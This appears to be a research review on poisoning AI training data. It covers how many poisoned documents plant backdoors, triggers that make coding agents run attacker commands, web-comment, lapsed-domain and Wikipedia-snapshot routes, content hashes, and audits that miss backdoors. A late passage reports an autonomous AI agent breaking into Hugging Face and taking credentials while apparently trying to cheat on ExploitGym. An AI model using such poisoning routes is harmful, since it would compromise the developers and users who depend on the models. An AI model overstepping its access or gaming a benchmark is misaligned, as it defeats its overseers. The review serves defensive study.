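*Phantom Transfer* also tested whether audits could find what the filters had missed. In the simplest audit, the researchers asked the model directly about its loyalties and favourite things, and GPT-5 judged whether something was wrong with the answers. The table gives the share of audits in which GPT-5 found something wrong. The standard attack made the model favour Reagan, and the backdoored version made it favour Catholicism only when the trigger was present.

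| Model | Standard attack | Backdoored version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 0% |
| Unpoisoned Gemma-3 | 30% | 10% |

Asking the models direct questions exposed every standard attack, and no data filter came close to that. But it also raised a false alarm in 30% of the audits of the unpoisoned model, and it often failed to identify the problem. The judge's explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of the audits of GPT-4.1, 30% of those of Gemma-3 and none of the others. The only unpoisoned model used for comparison was Gemma-3, so some of the difference for GPT-4.1 and OLMo-2 could be due to the type of model rather than the poison.

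Except on Gemma-3, the audits did much worse on the backdoored models because the auditor didn't know the trigger. Two other methods were less useful even for the standard attack. Petri, a program in which one model interrogates another, rated the poisoned models between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention, and the unpoisoned model 6.4. The second method, giving the model the beginning of a sentence about its loyalties to complete, raised suspicion in 60% of audits of Gemma-3 and all audits of OLMo-2, compared with 40% for the unpoisoned model.

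### The experiment that is missing

The existing results best fit an attacker who supplies most of a fine-tuning set. That could be a company selling a finished dataset or, as with Olmo 3, the maker of a model that writes synthetic answers, though there is no sign that anyone abused that position. A contributor who can add only a few hundred examples seems much less dangerous, at least when the poison has no trigger.

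To test whether filters fail in more ordinary conditions, researchers could poison between 0.1% and 50% of a realistic fine-tuning set with answers of normal length. They would run each filter on the mixture, retrain the model on what was left, and compare it with a model trained after removing the same number of examples at random. The filters should include human reviewers, a stronger judge than the attacker's, and a whole-dataset method like SALVE. Each condition would need several training runs, with and without a trigger, and some runs should train every weight.

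If the attack failed at a poisoning rate of 5% even without a filter, a developer could protect itself fairly well by limiting how much data it takes from any one source. If the attack still worked at 1% and the filters did no better than removing data at random, filtering would offer almost no protection against a careful attacker.

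## How much poison gets through, and how much is enough?

Researchers disagree about whether an attack needs a certain number of poisoned documents or a certain share of the training data. If the share matters, a developer could weaken an attack by adding clean data, and a large corpus is hard to poison. For example, poisoning 0.1% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix would take 5.9 billion tokens, or roughly 3.5 million documents of 1,680 tokens each.

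If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus, adding clean data doesn't help, and a filter has to be nearly perfect. Suppose 250 poisoned documents are enough and the attacker plants 10,000. The filter then has to catch more than 97.5% of them, however large the corpus is.

### From a percentage to a number of documents

Early experiments measured the amount of poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and applied DPO.

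Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, and another made it repeat its private instructions. The third had no trigger and made the model favour one product over another, or a false claim over a true one. The fourth attack, a trigger meant to unlock harmful answers, did not make the finished models measurably less safe.

The gibberish attack survived at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens. But every model trained on the same amount of data, so a lower rate always meant fewer poisoned tokens. The experiment therefore can't show whether the rate or the number of poisoned tokens mattered.

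Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, usually on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each corpus to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

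The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, with a rise of 50 meaning noticeably worse text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

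A second experiment tried instead to make a model switch from English to German after a trigger. The researchers continued pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, at poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the rate.

The number also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. They fitted a curve to the results for a dataset of n examples, k of them poisoned:

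attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−(0.86^k))

On this curve, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas might fit equally well, but a hundredfold increase in the data clearly made little difference. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, mattered much more. In a similar test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers lowered the learning rate by a factor of 16.

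These results do not show whether 250 documents would be enough to harm users of a commercial model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The largest corpus in the study had 260 billion tokens, and Olmo 3's was about 23 times as large.

Souly and colleagues also did not put their models through realistic later training. When they trained the poisoned Pythia model on up to 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, the backdoor almost disappeared. These examples stood in for safety training, which teaches a model to refuse requests that an attacker wants it to answer. But the examples targeted the behaviour the attacker had planted, and a developer can't write such examples for a behaviour it doesn't know about.

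### From a comment section to the corpus

An attacker also has to get the documents into the corpus, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle. It points out that an attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make that page longer.

Graf and colleagues estimated how often a stranger's comment on a web page would end up in training data. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the chances of the comment passing each step along the way. They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release, replaced comments in saved copies of the pages with poisoned ones, and ran the copies through the text extraction and filters used for Olmo 3.

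| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes the fixed rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Multiplying the last three rows shows that 5.5% of the extracted comments survive filtering. The whole calculation is then:

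0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker who picked pages at random would have to try about 190,000 of them to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus (250 / 0.0013). Nearly all of the failures would be pages with no comment section, so a program that recognised comment sections would need to post only about 6,300 comments. Adding a filter that caught 90% of the remaining poison would raise that to about 63,000, which would be harder for a spammer but still feasible.

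The existing filters barely distinguished the poison from ordinary comments. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with poisoned comments. The researchers had GPT-4.1 revise the poisoned comments over several rounds, but this did not significantly raise the pass rate. The filters would probably have rejected most of the lost pages even without the poison.

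Some of the assumptions favour the attacker. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, so their estimate leaves out moderators and spam protection. In a related sample, only about 23% of pages with comment sections accepted comments from people without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would have to search about 820,000 pages to find enough of them, assuming comments there survived as often as comments on other pages.

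The figure of 250 may also be too low for comments. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the poisoned comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text matters, an attacker would have to post about 213,000 comments for around 8,400 to survive, which would match the 250 documents. Neither study tested whether short documents work as well as long ones.

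Strangers could also try to put text on many pages at once through advertisements, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement only loads when a browser runs the page's code. When the researchers visited 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run the code, most of the advertisements loaded, but inside separate frames whose text the crawler couldn't read. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, none of it written by an advertiser.

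Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose before training. How likely poison is to survive this rewriting depends heavily on the kind of poison. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase between 257 and 310 poisoned documents of each kind.

| Planted text | Share of documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | 1.0% |
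| A trigger followed by a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting is therefore a good defence against the gibberish attack, for which 250 documents were enough. About 21,000 gibberish documents would have to reach the rewriting stage for 250 to survive, compared with about 380 documents praising a brand. The figure for harmful answers is the trigger's survival rate. The harmful answer itself survived in 70% of documents, but it could not teach the model a backdoor without its trigger.

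Developers could also filter text by where it sits on the page. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extraction, or applying stricter checks to them. Removing them would keep out poison posted in comments without anyone having to recognise it, but would also discard useful discussions. Neither measure would stop an attacker who owns the website.

### What later training removes

Poison that reaches the corpus still has to survive fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues pretrained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on poisoned text that favoured one company over a competitor, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations and safety examples. They compared the probability each model gave to a sentence favouring the attacker's company with the probability it gave to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, models poisoned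 at a rate of 0.1% gave the attacker's version the higher probability than clean models did.

| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

All five models learned the preference about equally well, but fine-tuning removed more of it from the larger ones. If the trend continued, this kind of propaganda would have almost no effect on a commercial model. However, Zhang and colleagues planted similar preferences at the same rate and could still measure them after fine-tuning in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The two teams used different fine-tuning data, which might explain why their results differ.

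*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found the opposite trend for a more dangerous behaviour. The researchers wanted a command-line agent to download and run an attacker's program whenever it encountered a trigger. They pretrained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, again with a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The models then went through fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR, all on clean data.

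One kind of trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary file path that could already exist on the victim's machine. The researchers gave each finished agent about 1,000 requests, ran each request 32 times, and counted it as a success for the attack if the agent issued the malicious command at least once. The results are averages of three training runs.

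| Parameters | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In a single attempt, the largest model issued the command 50.9% of the time with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% with the rare one. Results also varied a lot between training runs. With the ordinary trigger, the middle-sized model's success rate over 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

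Clean training did very little to remove the backdoor. In the largest model, the ordinary trigger worked 92.0% of the time after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RLVR. Without a trigger, the finished models almost never issued the command, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

The form of the poison may explain part of the difference from Graf and colleagues' results. Most of the successful poison stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact, in documents that looked like ordinary technical writing. When the researchers instead used example conversations, success rates on the largest model fell to 3.2% and 0.0%. Graf and colleagues also used example questions and answers. The researchers suggest that a model learns a stated rule as knowledge, which later training does not correct, whereas training on new conversations can overwrite a pattern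 learned from example conversations.

The number of documents was far higher than 250. A rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 of these fairly short documents. The researchers also tried smaller doses of the rare-trigger poison on the largest model, with one training run each:

| Poisoned documents | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
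| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |

The smallest dose was slightly more effective than the middle one, which the researchers attributed to chance. In five further runs, with models of all three sizes, 250 documents had no effect.

The comparison with Souly and colleagues is a little unfair, because these documents averaged only about 200 tokens. The 250 documents contained about 50,000 tokens in total, an eighth of the amount in the gibberish experiment. But 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than in that experiment, and the trigger still worked for only 1.4% of requests. It seems to take much more poison to make an agent run a particular command after three further stages of training than to make an unfinished model produce gibberish.

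It's still unclear whether the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the rare trigger worked for 20.8% of requests in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but for only 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. The extra clean data may have diluted the poison, but the difference could also be chance, since each figure comes from a single run and results in this experiment vary so much.

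### Why clean data has different effects

Graf and colleagues trained each of their models on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same poisoning rate gave larger models more poisoned text. The 65-million-parameter model at a rate of 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were both trained on between 260,000 and 285,000 poisoned tokens. Before fine-tuning, their preferences had shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, respectively. The similar effect despite a tenfold difference in share suggests that the number of poisoned tokens can matter even for poison without a trigger. The models also differed in size, so this comparison is rough.

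In other experiments, clean data clearly weakened the poison. *Phantom Transfer* found that its attack depended on the poisoned share of the data, although a developer needs enough trusted clean data to dilute the poison. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites two more cases. In an experiment on subliminal learning, drawing a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher almost stopped the trait from passing to the student. In an RLHF experiment, poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data was not enough to plant a backdoor that worked for all harmful requests.

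Clean data may weaken poison only when the two conflict, as a reader suggested to explain the results in *Phantom Transfer*. That could reconcile these results with the earlier ones. An ordinary web page contains no trigger and doesn't compare the attacker's two companies, so a billion more such pages teach the model nothing about the trigger or the comparison. This would also explain why 200 poisoned prompts worked about equally well in RLVR datasets of different sizes.

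Clarke and colleagues found a third possibility, in which clean data makes the poison stronger. They instructed a model to speak German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts that all contained the same user name. The lists contained no German. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists that a normal model had written for other users, the Qwen3 model answered in German for 72% of prompts that contained the name and for none of the others.

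Longer training doesn't explain this, because the model still produced no German after training on only the poisoned lists for the same number of steps. Adding general instructions and answers had no such effect, so the added data also had to resemble the poison.

The researchers' explanation is that in the poisoned lists, the name and the task always appear together. The model can't tell which of them goes with speaking German, and tends to attribute it to the task, which has nothing to do with ordinary conversation. Clean lists show that the task alone doesn't go with German, which leaves the name. They express this in a simple statistical model:

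strength of the backdoor = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × m))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to connecting the behaviour with the task and with the name. The researchers use 50 and 1,500 as illustrative values. With 5,000 poisoned examples, the strength is then:

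- 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03, with no clean examples
- 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.76, with 100,000 clean examples of the same kind
- about 0.03 again with 100,000 unrelated examples, because q is 0.

The effect also occurs without hidden signals in numbers. In another experiment, the poison was 600 answers that gave archaic names for birds, again with a particular user name. Models trained on these alone talked like somebody from the 19th century in at most 10% of their answers to general questions from that user. When the researchers added 20,000 answers with modern bird names to the training data, the rate rose to 72% for Qwen3 and 77% for a Gemma model.

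This is a problem for developers who filter or test their data in separate batches. In a training set of 30,000 number lists, the German backdoor worked 0% of the time when every list was poisoned and 58.7% of the time when 30% were. A developer who tested a fully poisoned delivery by training a model on it alone would not have found the backdoor. If the developer had then replaced most of the delivery with clean examples of the same kind as a precaution, the backdoor would have appeared. Clarke and colleagues suggest standardising features that reveal an example's source, such as templates, before mixing data from different suppliers. They haven't tested this, and their language-model experiments cover only fine-tuning of two fairly small models.

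An attacker may simply want to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with clean ones of the same size and training length. They measured how much the poison raised perplexity on clean text and found, approximately:

relative rise in perplexity = C × (poisoning rate)^b

The values of C and b change with the model's size and the length of training. If b were 1, cutting the poisoning rate to a tenth would cut the damage to a tenth, and if b were 2, to a hundredth. Halder and colleagues prove that b should normally be 2 under smooth conditions, because small changes to a model's weights do very little harm when the weights are already at their best. They measured values that weren't whole numbers, and suggest that rare but informative examples are responsible. In their theory the share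 of poisoned data determines the damage, but the measurements alone don't settle the dispute, because within each comparison a higher share also meant more poisoned tokens.

A campaign that feeds random junk to AI crawlers would therefore probably have to supply a noticeable share of the corpus, even after developers have removed what looks like junk. A campaign that uses a trigger might need far fewer documents, but it would affect only prompts that contain the trigger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publishers could protect their work with such a backdoor by putting the trigger on their own pages, so that a chatbot that retrieved a page would produce nonsense. Website owners can add text to their pages without relying on an open comment section.

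None of these studies measured the effect of a public poisoning campaign on a deployed model. The researchers planted the poison themselves, and the pretraining experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters. To get better evidence, Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large pretraining runs, at several rates, and check which ones remain when training ends.

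## Are public datasets harder to poison?

If a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor, it matters a lot who can add them to a popular public dataset. Outsiders can inspect these datasets, but some can also change them, even after the publisher has checked them.

### Datasets that change after publication

Publishers of large image collections often release only a list of web addresses, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, and leave users to download the images. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an attacker can change such a dataset long after its release. If a website's owner stops renewing its domain name, anyone can register the name and put a different image at the old address. Inspecting the list would not reveal the change, because the addresses stay the same.

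In 2022 the researchers looked up every domain in ten image datasets and priced those that had lapsed and were for sale. The table shows six of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | Released | Images | Share on lapsed domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
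| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

The best-known result is that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. For a $1,000 budget, the paper's table gives minimum shares of 0.01% to 0.61%, but its text gives 0.02% to 0.79%. The discrepancy hardly matters, because earlier attacks on image models often needed only 0.01% of the data.

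Even a new dataset can be vulnerable. COYO-700M came out during the study, and on the day of its release an attacker with $1,000 could already have controlled 0.1% of its images. Its publisher had taken nearly a year to collect the list, and some domains had lapsed in that time.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers rented six lapsed domains from each one and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) and leaving the captions unchanged. A model trained on this copy to match images with captions misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. This success rate doesn't carry over to language models, but a text dataset distributed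 as a list of web addresses would have the same weakness.

Distributing a dataset as a list of web addresses also weakens the argument that a public dataset has many inspectors, because they may not all examine the same files. The images at those addresses may have changed since a team checked them last year, so its check doesn't necessarily cover what somebody downloads today.

### Edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot

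A dataset that contains the text itself avoids this problem, but an attacker can still tamper with the text just before the publisher copies it. Wikipedia regularly publishes snapshots of all its articles, and developers train on these instead of the live site. Volunteers undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes, but if Wikipedia copies an article before they undo the edit, the snapshot keeps the malicious version permanently.

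Carlini's team found that Wikipedia's snapshots copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could have timed an edit to land just before an article was copied. The team made no edits themselves, but estimated from past editing records that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. Estimates for Wikipedias in other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Their median was higher, at 8.2%, mainly because the timing of smaller snapshots is easier to predict. The researchers consider such high rates unlikely in practice, since Wikipedia limits rapid editing and blocks abusive accounts.

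An attacker might need far less than 6.5%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up 0.04% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, or about 2.4 billion tokens. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment contained about 420,000 tokens, less than 0.02% of the Wikipedia and Wikibooks total. Editors would probably notice 250 long passages of gibberish, but undoing the edits after the snapshot was taken would not remove the passages from it.

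Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would have to keep an edit in place for much longer. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so this would protect about:

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90% of articles

Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made during that day. That would raise the share of malicious edits caught from about 50% to 90%. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report that it adopted either remedy. Because Wikipedia's edit history is public, a dataset publisher could get much of the same benefit on its own by using an older snapshot and discarding any version that editors later reversed.

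### What a content hash can catch

For datasets published as lists of image addresses, the researchers recommended that publishers post a content hash of every image, so that the user's software could discard any image that had since changed. An image already poisoned when the publisher calculated its hash would still match.

A hash protects only the data it covers. LAION-5B's original hashes covered the image addresses and captions, so they did not protect the images. The table compares these with a hash of each item's content, calculated when the publisher collected it.

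| Event | Hash of the address and caption | Hash of the content |
|---|---|---|
| A domain's new owner replaces an image | Matches | Doesn't match |
| A website resizes an image for harmless reasons | Matches | Doesn't match |
| An employee alters the developer's copy of an image | Matches | Doesn't match |
| Wikipedia copies an article during an attack | Matches | Matches |
| The publisher collects a page that already contains poison | Matches | Matches |

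CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B have since added hashes of their images. COYO-700M uses a hash that tolerates small changes to an image, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it. MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, which came out after the first version of the paper, had no image hashes when the researchers revised it.

Hashes protect a dataset only if someone checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download programs for each dataset could verify them. They added a checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains, but the option only protects users who turn it on. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, reports the same mistake in coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and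 Google. In a flaw called Plugin4Shell, the agents used a hash to select an approved version of a plugin but never checked that the installed files matched it.

Checking hashes can also remove a lot of good data. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized, compressed or otherwise changed the other 1.8 million. A strict check would discard 62% of the surviving images, nearly all of them probably harmless. A text collection like Dolma 3 avoids this problem because the publisher distributes the files itself.

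### Poisoned data and models for coding agents

Publishers also share checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 post on Microsoft's security blog, that a poisoned dataset or checkpoint can lead to an attacker's code running on a user's machine. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how well an attack with a poisoned checkpoint works in *Kerkoporta*, a paper that shares three authors with the blog post. Their attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes the result as an improved coding assistant.

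The researchers used Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, and about 2,400 coding tasks that a larger model had solved correctly. They added poisoned examples in which the agent issues a harmful command after a tool returns text containing a trigger. One version of the command deleted the user's work, another leaked the commands the user ran, and a third let the attacker connect to the machine. For each poisoned example they also added a matching clean one, to teach the model to issue the command only when the trigger was present.

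They calculated the poisoning rate relative to the original clean examples. If r is that rate, the poisoned share of the whole training set is:

r / (1 + 2r)

The table shows how often the attack worked on five software projects that were not in the training data. The researchers tested the lowest poisoning rates only with the command that leaked information.

| Rate given in the paper | Share of the whole training set | Attack success rate |
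|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Up to 8.3% | 0% |
| 25% | 16.7% | 33% to 63% |
| 50% | 25% | 84% to 95% |

At the two higher poisoning rates, the attack worked 86% to 100% of the time on new tasks of the same kind as the training tasks. This may explain why Boisvert and colleagues, who trained and tested on the same benchmark, needed to poison only about 2% of their data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* planted its backdoor by poisoning only 0.1% of its training data, but that was about 500,000 documents, while the highest rate here required roughly 1,200 poisoned examples.

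The researchers then used reinforcement learning to repair the damage that fine-tuning had done to the models' ordinary coding ability, and the backdoor remained intact. In the smaller model, the attack succeeded 94.8% of the time before this stage and 96.2% after it. Fine-tuning had lowered that model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, from 42.9% to 38.1%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 40.9%. On an easier test, the model scored higher than the original, which would give users a reason to download it. The larger model's SWE-bench score fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and didn't recover, although the loss was much smaller when the researchers left out tasks that timed out.

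An experiment by Syros and colleagues shows why access to training data matters. In the poisoned examples, the model's written reasoning explicitly mentioned the trigger. When the researchers removed those remarks from the training data, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects dropped to 1% or less. An LLM judge that read the dataset would probably have noticed the remarks, but a user who downloads only the checkpoint has no dataset to examine. The experiment doesn't show how easily a stranger could poison somebody else's dataset, because the attacker controlled all the data and the training procedure.

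A checkpoint can have a backdoor even without any poisoned data. In Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), researchers planted one by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a model, and found that advanced AI agents could detect the unusual edits.

### Incidents on hosting sites

Most well-documented attacks through hosting sites used malicious code against computers. None of the incidents below involved data designed to change what a model learns.

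In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had used a malicious dataset to break into its systems. According to trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*, the dataset ran code on a machine that processes uploads. (RCE, or remote code execution, means running code on somebody else's machine.) The intruder, an autonomous AI agent, then collected passwords and keys and reached several internal clusters over a weekend. Elastic Security Labs, a security software company's research team, reports that the agent accessed no customer content except five datasets of solutions to the ExploitGym and CyberGym challenges. OpenAI says the agent was trying to cheat on ExploitGym. Hugging Face has since fixed the flaws and replaced the affected credentials, according to ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI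 Agent*.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the intruder altered any training data. But an attacker with enough access to a host could try to replace a popular dataset, and a developer who had saved the original hashes could detect the change.

Attackers have also disguised malicious code as a model. Hive Security, a security blog, describes a fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face that copied the description of a real model and stole passwords from Windows computers. It reached the top of the site's trending list, with more than 244,000 downloads within 18 hours. Safer file formats can prevent some attacks of this kind. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that one of them, SafeTensors, blocks code hidden in a file of weights but can't prevent malicious behaviour by the model itself. Similarly, a plain text dataset can plant a backdoor in a model trained on it,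 even if the dataset contains no code.

Names on these sites can be misleading too. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that after somebody deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name. A program that fetches a model by its old address could then download a stranger's model. Unit 42 demonstrated this with models, but dataset addresses on the site also combine an account name and a title. Prompt Risk DB describes a researcher who registered an organisation on Hugging Face under a company's name, which some of the company's employees joined, thinking it was official. Either method could deliver poisoned data to a developer who trusts the name. A saved hash of the original data would reveal a replacement, but wouldn't help a developer whose first download came from the impostor.

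### What openness gives each side

Attackers can test their poison against published filters, but this probably helps only when they control the whole training example. Testing would have helped little with Graf and colleagues' web comments, because whether a page passed Olmo 3's filters depended mostly on the rest of its text, but it worked well for the complete answers in *Phantom Transfer*. A publisher could therefore release its data and cleaning rules but keep one tampering check secret, so that outsiders could still inspect the data but attackers couldn't test against that check.

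Poison in a public dataset can spread to other datasets built from it. Carlini and colleagues noticed that people rarely downloaded the largest image datasets in full because they used smaller collections drawn from them. Two of these, LAION-Aesthetics and the Public Multimodal Dataset, consist almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en. An attacker who poisoned LAION-2B-en could therefore reach developers who had never used it directly.

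Sharing a public dataset can make it more likely that every developer's model is poisoned at once, even if the dataset is safer for each developer. Suppose 20 developers each have a 5% chance of using a poisoned private collection. If they all switch to one public dataset with a 1% chance of being poisoned, the expected number of poisoned models falls from 1 to 0.2, but all 20 models will be poisoned if that dataset is.

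- With separate collections and independent attacks, the chance that all 20 are poisoned is 0.05^20, which is practically zero.
- With the shared dataset, it is 1%.

A single developer would sensibly choose the public dataset, but a government worried about many models failing at once might prefer that developers didn't all depend on the same one. However, one discovery of poison in shared data can protect every developer, but only if the publisher issues a warning and each developer knows which version it used, including any copy inside a smaller collection.

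### Searches for deliberate poison

Carlini's team also searched two public datasets for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack. They looked for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now served different images. In CC3M, they compared current images with the originals. Among domains with more than ten images, one met both conditions, but its new owner was a speculator who returned an advertisement for every request. A stricter comparison found two more, both harmless.

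LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had kept the original images, only their embeddings. By August 2022, about 183 million of its images on 4.2 million domains had changed. The researchers examined a few thousand of the domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

This result is reassuring about large attacks, since an attacker trying to control many images cheaply would favour domains that host many. The search could easily have missed a small attack, because it covered only about one in a thousand of the domains with changed images. It also couldn't have found poison already present when the publishers first collected the images. Both datasets pair images with captions, so the result is weak evidence about the text used to train language models.

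Searching a text corpus made from Common Crawl for poison would be harder. Carlini and colleagues point out that there is no trusted original to compare it with, and that web pages constantly change for ordinary reasons. They suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many websites, so an attacker would have to control more of them. That might work for a widely repeated fact, but it would remove most original writing.

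### Fixed, traceable and inspected data

How easily a dataset can be poisoned depends less on whether it is public than on whether it is fixed, traceable and inspected. A dataset is fixed if every user gets the same content and can verify that. It is traceable if somebody can find out where each item came from. It is inspected if somebody has checked it for tampering as well as low quality.

| Data | Fixed | Traceable | Inspected for tampering |
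|---|---|---|---|
| Public list of addresses without hashes | No | To a web address, which may have a new owner | Each user sees a different copy |
| Wikipedia snapshot | Yes | To the account and time of each edit | By volunteers, sometimes too late |
| Public web text such as Dolma 3 | Yes | To a page, but often not to its writer | Mostly checked for quality instead |
| Private work by known contractors | If the developer stores and hashes it properly | To a person | Only if the developer does it |
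| User chats collected every day | No | To an account | Only if the developer does it |

Publishing a dataset helps mainly by letting more people inspect it and confirm that the data is fixed and traceable, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will. A small company would probably be safer with a fixed, well-documented public corpus than with its own weekly crawl of the web. But it would probably be safer with a modest private collection from contractors it knows, if it keeps good records and checks their work, than with a public list of web addresses that has no hashes.

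## Can a customer check what the platform did?

A fixed, carefully inspected dataset protects a customer only if the host trains on it. A dishonest host, or an intruder on its machines, could add examples, skip steps to save money or edit the weights before delivery. The customer might see nothing wrong with the returned model.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes this risk for image classifiers. In its scenario, a customer sends a trainer data and a network design, and receives the trained weights. The trainer can change the data, the training settings or the weights. The customer accepts the model if it is accurate enough on test images that the trainer has never seen.

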